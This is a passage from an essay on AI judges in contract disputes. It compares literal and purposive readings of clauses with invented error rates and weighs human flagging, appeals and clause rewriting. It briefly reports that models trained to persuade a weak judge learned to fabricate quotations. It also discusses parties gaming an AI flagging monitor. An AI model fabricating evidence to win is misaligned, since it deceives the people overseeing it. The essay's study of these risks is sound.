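In the last two rows, the purposive judge loses her advantage once she errs in 20% of ordinary cases. She then errs in 20% of both kinds of case, so her total error rate is 20% whatever the mix. Parties might also learn to disguise their use of gaps. If this raised her error rate in divergent cases from 20% to 50%, and she still erred in only 5% of ordinary cases, her total would be 14%, which is still lower than the total for the judge who follows the wording.

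The table is a bit unfair to the purposive judge because it assumes that parties look for gaps whichever judge decides. Cole has much less reason to bury his notice on page 140 if the judge will see through it. Parties can exploit the wording judge through gaps and the purposive judge through persuasion, so a fairer comparison may give the wording judge 20% divergent cases and the purposive judge 5%. The purposive judge then errs in 5.75% of cases if nobody learns to persuade her, and in 24.75% if parties do learn and her error rate in ordinary cases rises to 25%.

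So the choice depends mostly on how easy it is to persuade the purposive judge to set aside a plain rule. All these rates are invented, but the experiments on debate training support the worry about persuasion. Critics rewarded for persuading a weak judge learned to make up quotations.

A party to a lawsuit normally gets few chances to test its case on the judge beforehand. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party to a construction dispute submit its case alone and receive a simulated decision, using the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. The association intends it for planning and settlement, where it could do a lot of good. Ruiz, for example, might learn that his claim is weak before he spends $2,500 on it.

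A party could also try several versions of the same facts on the AI and keep whichever one wins. A builder with hundreds of contracts would benefit more from this than a homeowner with one. In a real arbitration, the other side replies and a person reviews the draft, so a submission tuned this way could still fail. These checks are weaker if the arbitrator mostly reads the AI's summaries, because the tuning may have affected those too.

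### Should the contract state its purpose?

The simplest way to help an AI judge is to write the purpose into the clause. The notice clause could end with "so that the owner can object before the work is done". Ruiz's email clearly serves that purpose and Cole's footnote doesn't. A party who disagrees with the AI can at least quote the sentence it relied on.

Nunes and colleagues came closest to testing this, since every rule in their experiments came with a sentence stating its purpose. But they ran no version without that sentence, so the results don't show how much difference it made.

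The sentence is easy to write, but the two sides have to agree on it, and agreeing on why a clause exists can be harder than agreeing on ten days. The contract should also limit how the judge uses the purpose, perhaps by allowing it to excuse a missed formality but never to add a new one. Ruiz and Cole would then both be paid. An owner might accept that because he could tell his staff to read the footnotes, whereas nobody can prepare for a formality that a judge invents later.

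### Flagging the odd cases for a person

The AI could instead apply the wording in every case and pass a case to a human whenever the result seems to defeat the clause's purpose. It would need to understand the purpose well enough to notice the conflict, but would have no authority to resolve it.

Suppose the AI flags 80% of divergent cases and mistakenly flags 10% of ordinary ones, and the person who receives the flagged cases gets 10% of them wrong. The AI decides the remaining cases itself, getting the divergent ones wrong and the ordinary ones right.

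| Situation | Cases that go to a person | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases are divergent | 13.5% | 2.35% |
| Parties raise this to 20% | 24% | 6.4% |
| Parties also learn to avoid the flag, so the AI catches only 30% of divergent cases | 14% | 15.4% |

On these assumptions, flagging does better than either judge in the earlier table, but it requires a person to decide roughly one case in seven, or one in four after parties start to exploit gaps. In the last row, the person's workload falls almost back to where it started, while errors more than double. An administrator who watched only the number of flagged cases would think things were going well. To detect the extra errors, she would also have to send the person a random sample of unflagged cases.

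The evidence on whether models can do this flagging is indirect. The models that labeled Supreme Court opinions chose "unknown" or "hard to say" more often when the human annotators disagreed. The judge in the coffee-ordering system also often noticed problems, but that helps only if someone is responsible for acting on them.

The arbitration association has a person review every case, which should catch conflicts that the AI misses. This takes more of the arbitrator's time, and she may read the hundredth sensible draft less carefully than the first. The two designs would work well together. In Ruiz's case, the AI could add a line to its draft warning the arbitrator that the result depends on the difference between an email and a letter.

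### An appeal to someone who can consider purpose

Lat proposes trying AI judges in minor cases if everyone consents, possibly with a right to appeal to a human judge. He had waited months for a trial over his own traffic ticket, for example, and would happily have accepted an instant ruling from a "judge-bot", since the stakes were low and human judges have blind spots too. Lat also reports the doubts of Frank Pasquale, a law professor who thinks AI can't appreciate the gravity of something like sentencing. That objection is weaker when AI is used for parking and speeding fines.

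If the losing party can appeal, the AI doesn't have to recognize a divergent case, because the losing party does. Ruiz knows that the owner told him to go ahead, so he has good reason to appeal. Divergent cases would also make up a larger share of the appeal judge's cases than of the AI's, which favors reading rules by their purpose on appeal.

Baseball's challenge system shows that a quick appeal can work and that limiting failed challenges makes people choose their challenges with some care. But a baseball appeal goes from a person to a machine that applies the wording, while Lat's would go from a machine to a person. The Pine Tar Case is a closer match because the league president could consider what the rule was for. He reached a better result than the umpires, but the teams didn't finish the game until 25 days after it began.

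The price of an appeal determines whose cases get a second look. Suppose an appeal costs $2,500, Ruiz can't recover the fee, and he has an 80% chance of winning $3,000. On average he would get back $2,400, so appealing isn't worth it. A company that expects the same clause to come up in fifty later disputes might still pay. A cheaper appeal would be fairer to Ruiz, but it would also encourage people with hopeless cases to appeal, and each appeal uses up the human time that the AI was supposed to save.

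### Rewriting the clause after each failure

After these two disputes, someone could change "by letter" to "by letter or email" and add that the notice must appear on the first page. The AI could then decide both kinds of case correctly by following the wording. Baseball's rulemakers similarly revised the wording of their rule after the Pine Tar Case. RubricArmor revises rubrics before training begins, which made them better but still far from perfect.

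A new clause doesn't help Ruiz, whose contract has the old one. It will also have gaps. For example, Cole can put his notice on the first page in gray type. Only the parties can change a private contract, and they are unlikely to agree on a change just after a fight over payment. An organization that publishes standard building contracts could revise the clause for everyone who uses them if it heard about the cases, but confidential awards make that harder.

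The arbitration association does see the awards, and its AI learned from earlier ones. If the association retrained the AI on awards in which arbitrators had granted payment to contractors who sent emails instead of letters, it might start to draft awards the same way. This would be quicker than rewriting thousands of contracts, and probably fairer to people like Ruiz. But the contracts would still require a letter, and an owner who read his contract carefully would have no way of knowing that an email was now enough.
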